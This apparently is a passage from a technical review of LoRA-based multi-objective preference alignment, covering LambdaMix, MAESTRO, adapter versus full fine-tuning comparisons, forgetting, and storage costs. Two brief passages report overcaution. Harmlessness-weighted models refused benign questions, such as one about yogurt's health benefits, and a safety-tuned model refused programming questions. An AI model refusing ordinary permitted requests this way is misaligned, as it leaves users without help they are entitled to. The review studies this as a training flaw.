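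The comparison may also mix the effect of subtracting each prompt's average reward with the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. Without this step, LambdaMix appears to add the raw rewards and standardize only over the batch, which covers several prompts. It would then no longer compare each response with others to the same prompt, and all the responses to an easy prompt could receive positive scores. Testing a version that subtracts each prompt's average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation would separate the two effects.

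### Cost and the limit of two objectives

Karouzos and Aletras give the following costs for Qwen3.5-9B:

| Method | Training runs | Training responses | Adapter parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1 | 32,000 | 13.2 million |
| Weights in the prompt | 1 | 32,000 | 6.6 million |
| Merging two adapters | 2 | 64,000 | 13.2 million |
| HoE | 3 | 96,000 | 19.9 million |
| Separate models for five balances | 5 | 160,000 | 33.1 million |

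The LambdaMix paper doesn't report training time. As with Panacea, a developer can add the mixed adapters to the frozen weights once a user has chosen a balance.

Every task has two objectives, so the experiments don't show whether LambdaMix could balance three, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and empathy. Karouzos and Aletras leave larger numbers to future work. A third objective would require only one more adapter, but the schedule would have to cover a triangle of possible weights instead of a line, and four settings would leave most of the triangle untrained. As with Evolutionary Soups, users can turn harmlessness off, so Karouzos and Aletras recommend testing the available settings for harmful responses and restricting the settings where necessary.

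### Choosing which preference weights to train on

LambdaMix and Panacea both use a method for choosing preference weights that is fixed before training. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) argue in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that the best choice depends on the objectives and can't be known in advance. Their system, MAESTRO, adjusts the choice during training. It also uses LoRA, but it trains only one adapter, of rank 64, on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and puts the preference weights in the prompt ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful").

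MAESTRO draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter per objective. With two objectives, (1, 1) makes every balance equally likely, (5, 5) favours balances near the middle, and (0.5, 0.5) favours the extremes. Lee and colleagues found that (5, 5) was the best of these three for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness.

Training starts at (1, 1) and alternates between two steps. An adversary shifts the distribution towards weights on which the model performs badly, and PPO then trains the model on weights drawn from the new distribution. To find these weights, the adversary samples eight prompts with random weights and ranks the model's responses on each objective. A response's score is the weighted sum of its ranks, scaled from 0 to 1. The adversary then multiplies each number αᵢ of the distribution by exp(−ηgᵢ), where η is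 a step size and gᵢ estimates how much the average score would rise if αᵢ increased.

Suppose LambdaMix samples only two weight settings. With weights of (0.9, 0.1) the response scores 0.7, and with (0.1, 0.9) it scores 0.3. The estimates are then 0.22 for the first objective and −0.22 for the second. With η = 0.1, the distribution's parameters move from (1, 1) to (0.98, 1.02), and the average weight on the second objective rises from 0.50 to 0.51. Repeated steps in the same direction would shift more training toward the neglected objective.

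The weighted score is a flawed measure of bad service because it can be low even where the model can't improve. The model in the earlier example, which can reach only (0.7, 0.7), (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9), scores 0.9 at the extremes and 0.7 at equal weights even if it always picks the best of these. The adversary would therefore keep focusing training on weights near the middle, and using ranks instead of raw rewards doesn't change this. The shortfall from the best attainable score would be a better guide, but measuring it would require separately trained models.

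#### Results from one prompt-conditioned adapter

Despite this flaw, MAESTRO did well in tests with five random seeds. The hypervolumes below come from BeaverTails and Reddit post summaries. The training times are for harmlessness and helpfulness.

| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humour and helpfulness | Summary quality and faithfulness | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiC | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 | 20.1 |
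| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 | 20.4 |
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 | at least 18.8 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 | 9.0 |

MAESTRO also had the highest weighted reward at its worst setting on both pairs of objectives from BeaverTails. For harmlessness and helpfulness, it scored 0.76 and Bone Soups scored 0.41. On summaries, MAESTRO effectively tied with Bone Soups on hypervolume but had a lower weighted reward at its worst setting. The two reward models for summaries rank 44% of response pairs in the same order, which is close to independent, so there is little conflict for any method to balance. The reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness agree on only 26% of pairs.

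The other methods differ from MAESTRO in many ways, so these results don't show how much the adversary adds. The HH-RLHF plots compare it directly with fixed distributions. The adversary's advantage was modest when balancing harmlessness with helpfulness and much larger when balancing humour with helpfulness.

Lee and colleagues also scored the responses with reward models not used in training, and MAESTRO still scored higher than the other methods. On HH-RLHF, when harmlessness had most of the weight, models trained with any of the methods refused questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original harmlessness reward model gave high scores to these refusals, a problem that became clear when the new one penalised them.

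MAESTRO's success makes LambdaMix's lead over prompt conditioning less certain. When Lee and colleagues removed the part of MAESTRO's prompt that explains each objective, the model covered less of the range at the extremes. Karouzos and Aletras gave their prompt-based model only the weights beside labels like "pku_harmlessness", without explaining the objectives. Neither team tested the other's system, so it is unclear whether separate adapters would still give much wider control than a prompt that explains the weights.

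## Low-rank adapters compared with full fine-tuning

Experiments on LambdaMix and most earlier systems compared them with other ways of using adapters, so they don't show what a developer gives up by freezing the model. An adapter might earn a lower reward than full fine-tuning would, or it might earn the same reward but do more or less damage to the model's other abilities. Researchers have tested the first possibility much more thoroughly than the second, and rarely with helpfulness, harmlessness and empathy as the objectives.

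### Whether an adapter earns the same reward

The broadest comparison is *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines. The company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with full fine-tuning and with adapters of ranks 1 to 512. It tried a range of learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights, in every condition and compared the best result from each.

In the supervised experiments, the models made one pass through datasets of instructions and worked reasoning. High-rank adapters improved at nearly the same pace as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first but then learned more slowly, and those with lower ranks fell behind sooner. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, saw a similar pattern when it trained models to write clinical notes. With 30,000 examples, adapters of ranks 1 and 4 did worse than full fine-tuning, while those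 of rank 8 and above kept up.

Thinking Machines used reinforcement learning to train models on mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers, and adapters of every rank, even rank 1, peaked at about the same accuracy as full fine-tuning. *SRPO* (2026), a method for training models to reason, reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's score on a mathematics contest with a rank-128 adapter. Full fine-tuning scored 73.3%, so the gap is less than one of the contest's 30 problems. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes an experiment closer to preference alignment, in which adapters trained with PPO on human feedback matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

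The choice of layers matters too. The original LoRA paper recommended adapters only for the attention matrices, but Thinking Machines found that these did clearly worse than adapters on the feed-forward layers. The number of parameters doesn't explain the difference, since rank-256 adapters on attention (0.25 billion parameters) did worse than rank-128 adapters on the feed-forward layers (0.24 billion). Large batches also hurt adapters more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank didn't help.

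#### An earlier, less favourable result

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) also searched for the best learning rate for each method, but their adapters did worse. They trained Llama 2 7B on 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers. Full fine-tuning solved 49.7% of the test problems at its best. A rank-256 adapter matched it with 49.8%, but after four passes through the data, rank 64 had reached only 41.7% and rank 16 only 35.8%. When they trained on 20 billion tokens of ordinary Python code instead, even rank 256 fell short, with 22.4% compared with 26.3% for full fine-tuning.

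Thinking Machines agrees that adapters fall behind on very large datasets, and attributes this to their limited capacity. It cites an estimate that a network can store about two bits per parameter, and estimates that text contains roughly one bit of information per token. By these estimates, the 20 billion tokens of code would contain far more information than a rank-256 adapter can store.

That explanation fits the programming questions less well. A rank-64 adapter on all of Llama 2's linear layers has about 160 million parameters, enough to store 320 million bits, and the dataset holds roughly 73 million bits. By this count the adapter had more than enough capacity, yet it trailed full fine-tuning by eight points. Thinking Machines says it can't yet predict accurately when adapters will match full fine-tuning, and this result suggests that counting bits is not enough to predict it.

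### Ten times the learning rate

Adapters need a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Across 14 Llama and Qwen models, Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about 9.8 times that for full fine-tuning. The company has no full explanation for this roughly tenfold difference. Early evidence suggested a factor of 15 for very short runs, because the adapter matrix B starts at zero and the adapter has little effect until B has grown. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* is an independent replication on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The best rate was again around ten times higher, and adapters matched full fine-tuning on small datasets.

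A comparison that uses one learning rate for both methods will favour whichever method that rate suits. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained a model to recognise unsafe prompts, with 15 random seeds per method. At the initial learning rates, full fine-tuning led by about two percentage points, and the equivalence test was inconclusive. After a search for better rates on separate data, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, close enough to count as equivalent.

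Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, checked 64 papers on improved forms of LoRA and found that 46 used a fixed learning rate rather than searching for a good one. When they tuned the rate for plain LoRA and nine variants proposed as improvements, the best scores were within one or two percent of each other. Gains reported for new kinds of adapter in preference alignment may also come from poorly tuned baselines, unless the researchers tuned each kind separately.

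*Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow multi-step procedures in customer conversations. Full fine-tuning beat adapters of ranks 32 and 128 on every criterion. On insurance claims, a judge model rated full fine-tuning 4.47 for task completion and the rank-128 adapter 2.10.

The title attributes the gap to low rank, but quadrupling the rank narrowed the average gap on insurance claims only from 2.17 to 1.93. The gap was also smaller for technical support, at 0.90 with rank 32, although that dataset had more than twice as many conversations. If the adapters lacked capacity, the larger dataset should have produced the larger gap, unless insurance procedures are much harder to store. Too low a learning rate for the adapters could also produce a gap that a higher rank barely narrows, though this is only conjecture. The result is still a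 reason not to assume that adapters always suffice.

### Why reinforcement learning may need so little capacity

Thinking Machines expected rank 1 to be enough because a reward carries very little information. In the kind of reinforcement learning it used, called policy gradient, a response changes the weights by

advantage × the direction that makes this response more probable.

Computing that direction does not require the reward, so a response provides information about the reward only through one number, the advantage. An advantage with B distinguishable values carries at most log₂ B bits, or at most one bit when answers are graded only as right or wrong. In supervised training, every token of an example provides information.

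In one of the mathematics experiments, the model produced 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems. At one bit per answer, training could convey at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama has about 3 million parameters, nearly ten times that number.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) takes the idea much further with TinyLoRA, which trains far fewer numbers than a rank-1 adapter has. As *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains, TinyLoRA first approximates a frozen weight matrix by its largest singular values and vectors, UΣVᵀ. The change to the weights is then

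UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ,

where the matrices Pᵢ are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers vᵢ, and there can be as few as one of them.

The argument also applies to several objectives if training combines their rewards into one advantage per response, as LambdaMix does. LambdaMix trained on 32,000 responses. Reward models give finer scores than right or wrong, but even ten bits per response, enough to distinguish 1,024 levels, would total only 320,000 bits, while the adapters have 13.2 million parameters. A shortage of storage is therefore unlikely to explain why objectives conflict in such a system.

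The argument doesn't guarantee that an adapter can balance those objectives. A rank-1 adapter can shift a layer's output along only one direction, however many bits its parameters can store. Thinking Machines also tested only one reward at a time. DPO differs because the model trains on responses that people or other models wrote, and it can learn from their text as well as from the preference label. This may partly explain why PMoL, which uses DPO, did worse with ranks below 8.

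### Safety training and the loss of reasoning

Low-rank adapters sometimes balance safety and reasoning better than full fine-tuning does. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. They tested safety on 310 such requests and reasoning on mathematics, science and programming. Full fine-tuning made the models safer but worse at reasoning. Rank-1 adapters made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to its original level, with small losses in a few cases.

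Higher ranks did not improve the balance, and the adapters did not need to cover the whole network. Training only the up-projection, one of the three matrices in each feed-forward layer, worked at least as well as training all three. In the 14-billion-parameter model, adapting 16 of the 48 layers was often enough if they came from the middle. Full fine-tuning spread its changes over many directions in most layers, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman think these unnecessary changes interfered with reasoning.

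Both methods used the same learning rate, 0.00005, which weakens this comparison. If full fine-tuning works best at about a tenth of LoRA's rate, it may have changed the weights more than necessary, and a lower rate might have preserved more of the model's reasoning ability.

Some of the measured loss in reasoning may also have come from excessive refusal. The training data pair each harmful request with a short thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman mention that the fully fine-tuned model often refused programming questions unless the test began the answer for it. They removed that opening because they considered it unfair to models that reason before answering. A model that refuses to write a program fails the test even if it could still write one. A refusal is as useless to the user as a failed program, but a developer might fix it by adding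 harmless questions with proper answers to the training data.

#### When the theory favours a low rank

Xue and Mirzasoleiman support their explanation with a simplified mathematical model in which one linear layer first learns a base task, such as reasoning, and then a new task, such as safety. The new task's inputs contain a little random noise along the directions that the base task uses. That noise says nothing about the right answer, so full fine-tuning eventually sets the weights on those directions to zero and erases the base task. An adapter of rank r can change only r directions. If the new task needs k of them, at most r − k are left over to do damage, and the loss on the base task is at most about

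C × (r − k) / D.

C is the loss when the base task is completely forgotten. D, the base task's intrinsic dimension, is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A task that uses ten directions equally has a D of 10, and one dominated by a single direction has a D close to 1.

Suppose safety needs rank 1 and the developer chooses rank 4. If D is 118.5, one of the values Xue and Mirzasoleiman simulated, the bound is 2.5% of C, but if D is 1.2, the bound is above C and guarantees nothing. So a low-rank adapter should work best when the new behaviour is simple and the ability being preserved is complex.

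The theory overstates the case against full fine-tuning, because developers stop training long before noise could erase everything. But it led the researchers to an informative test, in which they gave safety training to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured how well it still followed instructions instead of how well it reasoned. LoRA no longer balanced safety and performance well. The researchers suggest that following instructions has a lower intrinsic dimension than reasoning, but they didn't measure this, and the model was also much smaller than the others. For a developer who wants to balance harmlessness with ordinary helpfulness, this failure may be more relevant than the successes on reasoning models.

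### Whether adapters forget less

Adapters also had mixed results in 2024 experiments by Biderman and colleagues, which tested whether models still did well on common-sense and science questions after learning to program. Full fine-tuning lowered the average score to 41.4%, while a rank-64 adapter kept it at 50.9%. The model with the adapter had also learned less programming, so this alone doesn't show a better balance between learning and forgetting. The rank-256 result is stronger evidence, because that model programmed as well as the fully fine-tuned one and still forgot less. On mathematics, full fine-tuning had a slightly better balance. After training on a broad mixture of instructions, which is closer to ordinary alignment data, models tuned with either method gave chat replies of similar quality.

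In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in the weights by comparing the singular vectors of each weight matrix before and after training. Full fine-tuning mostly adjusted the existing vectors slightly. LoRA added new vectors, which the researchers call intruder dimensions, that had large singular values and resembled none of the originals.

To test whether these vectors cause forgetting, the researchers shrank the largest one in each matrix. In a model trained on mathematics with a rank-256 adapter, shrinking these vectors to 30% of their size reduced forgetting by a third and accuracy by only 0.1%. Shrinking original vectors of similar size made forgetting worse.

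LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both learned the task equally well, but it forgot more at high learning rates. It also did worse when the researchers trained a model on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. MapReduce LoRA merges and restarts its adapters in much the same way. Its rounds return to the same objectives, which should limit how much the model forgets them, but its other abilities could still get worse.

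More recent results are also mixed. In *Least but not Last* (2026), LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning on one task at nearly equal accuracy (6.62 versus 5.30) and much less on another (0.43 versus 2.69). *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that plain LoRA caused a substantial loss of earlier skills, and that adding a penalty for moving away from the original model recovered roughly four percentage points.

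These findings complicate the advice to use a learning rate ten times higher. Thinking Machines chose rates by the loss or reward on the training task and didn't measure forgetting. In Shuttleworth and colleagues' experiments, higher rates increased forgetting while accuracy on the task hardly changed. A developer who trains an adapter for empathy and picks the rate with the highest empathy score could therefore lose more accuracy or harmlessness than necessary. Comparing several learning rates on all the objectives would be safer.

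### Full fine-tuning's low scores in PMoL

PMoL's experiments are the most direct comparison of the two methods on helpfulness, harmlessness and empathy. Full fine-tuning scored far below a single LoRA adapter on helpfulness and empathy, even though it can make any change that an adapter can.

Liu and colleagues write that they gave LoRA its "best-performing hyperparameters". They describe the full fine-tuning baseline only as DPO with all parameters trainable, and mention no search for its hyperparameters. If they trained both methods at a learning rate suited to LoRA, it would have been about ten times too high for full fine-tuning. This is conjecture, but it would explain a large deficit without any weakness in full fine-tuning itself.

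Competition with empathy does not seem to have been the main problem. When trained on only two objectives, without any empathy data, full fine-tuning still scored only 0.972 on helpfulness, compared with 1.492 for LoRA. Liu and colleagues trained LoRA and PMoL on each objective alone but didn't do the same with full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning had also scored poorly when trained on empathy alone, the fault would lie in the training rather than in how the method balances objectives.

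Another possible explanation is that the small adapter protected the model from overfitting. DPO made two passes through only 30,000 preference pairs, and full fine-tuning adjusts billions of weights that could memorise them. But full fine-tuning did well in the same paper's experiment with six objectives, so it is not consistently worse.

LoRA may also have performed below its best, because its adapter changed only the down-projection in each feed-forward layer. In Xue and Mirzasoleiman's experiments, that matrix gave the worst balance between safety and reasoning. The comparison in PMoL is therefore too weak to show that adapters balance these three objectives better. The gap between Evolutionary Soups and separate models for each balance doesn't show that adapters do worse, since those separate models may have been adapters too.

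### Memory, time and storage

The memory savings from low-rank adapters are much clearer. According to *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026), fully fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model can take over 100 gigabytes of GPU memory. A common setup uses 16 bytes per trained weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight and eight for the optimizer's two running averages. For 7 billion weights, that is 112 gigabytes.

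With a rank-16 adapter, the frozen weights take 14 gigabytes and the 40 million trained weights add 0.64 gigabytes. Both methods also need memory for the model's intermediate results, so the real saving is smaller than it appears from these figures. *SRPO* reports a saving of 66% in one place and 72% to 73% in another. Adapters save further memory with DPO because the frozen model, with its adapter switched off, can serve as the reference model. Full fine-tuning needs a second copy of the model unless the developer computes the reference probabilities in advance.

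Adapters save less time than memory. For a matrix of N by N weights, full fine-tuning takes about N² operations to compute the output, N² to pass the error back to earlier layers and N² to compute the gradient of the weights. LoRA skips the last step for the frozen matrix but adds about 6Nr operations for the adapter. Its share of the full cost is

(2N² + 6Nr) / 3N² = 2/3 + 2r/N.

With N = 4096, that is 67% at rank 16 and 79% at rank 256, the rank Li and colleagues recommend for HoE. In reinforcement learning the overall saving is even smaller, because the model must also generate the training responses, and an adapter doesn't speed that up.

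#### Storing eleven balances

Suppose a developer wants to offer eleven balances of helpfulness and harmlessness, with the weight on helpfulness running from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and the remaining weight on harmlessness. The calculation below assumes 16-bit storage and a model with Llama 2's dimensions, rounded to 7 billion parameters. Each adapter covers the four attention matrices and three feed-forward matrices in all 32 layers.

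Each unit of rank adds 4 × (4096 + 4096) parameters to a layer for attention and 3 × (4096 + 11,008) for the feed-forward part, or 78,080 in total. Across 32 layers, a rank-16 adapter has 40 million parameters and takes up 0.08 gigabytes. At rank 256, it takes up 1.28 gigabytes.

| What the developer stores | Rank 16 (GB) | Rank 256 (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven full copies | 154 | 154 |
| Two full copies, merged on demand | 28 | 28 |
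| One frozen model and eleven adapters | 14.9 | 28.1 |
| One frozen model and two adapters, mixed on demand | 14.2 | 16.6 |

Adapter rank doesn't affect the size of the full copies. At rank 16, nearly all the storage saving comes from sharing one frozen model, and mixing two adapters instead of storing eleven saves only another 0.7 gigabytes. Mixing saves more space at rank 256, where eleven adapters take up as much space as the model.

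It also matters more with a third objective, because steps of 0.1 then give 66 balances. Storing a full copy of the model for each balance would take 924 gigabytes. Storing the frozen model once would take 19.3 gigabytes with 66 rank-16 adapters, or 14.2 with three. The greater saving is then in training, because the developer trains three adapters instead of 66.

Once a developer merges an adapter into the frozen weights, that copy of the model has a single balance of preferences. To serve users with different balances from one copy, the server has to keep the adapters separate. Thinking Machines notes that current software can apply many adapters in the same batch. Besides disk storage, separate adapters require some extra computation, but little at low rank. An adapter of rank r adds about 2r/N of the computation for an N × N weight matrix. When N is about 4,000, that is 0.8% for one rank-16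 adapter and 1.6% for a mixture of two.
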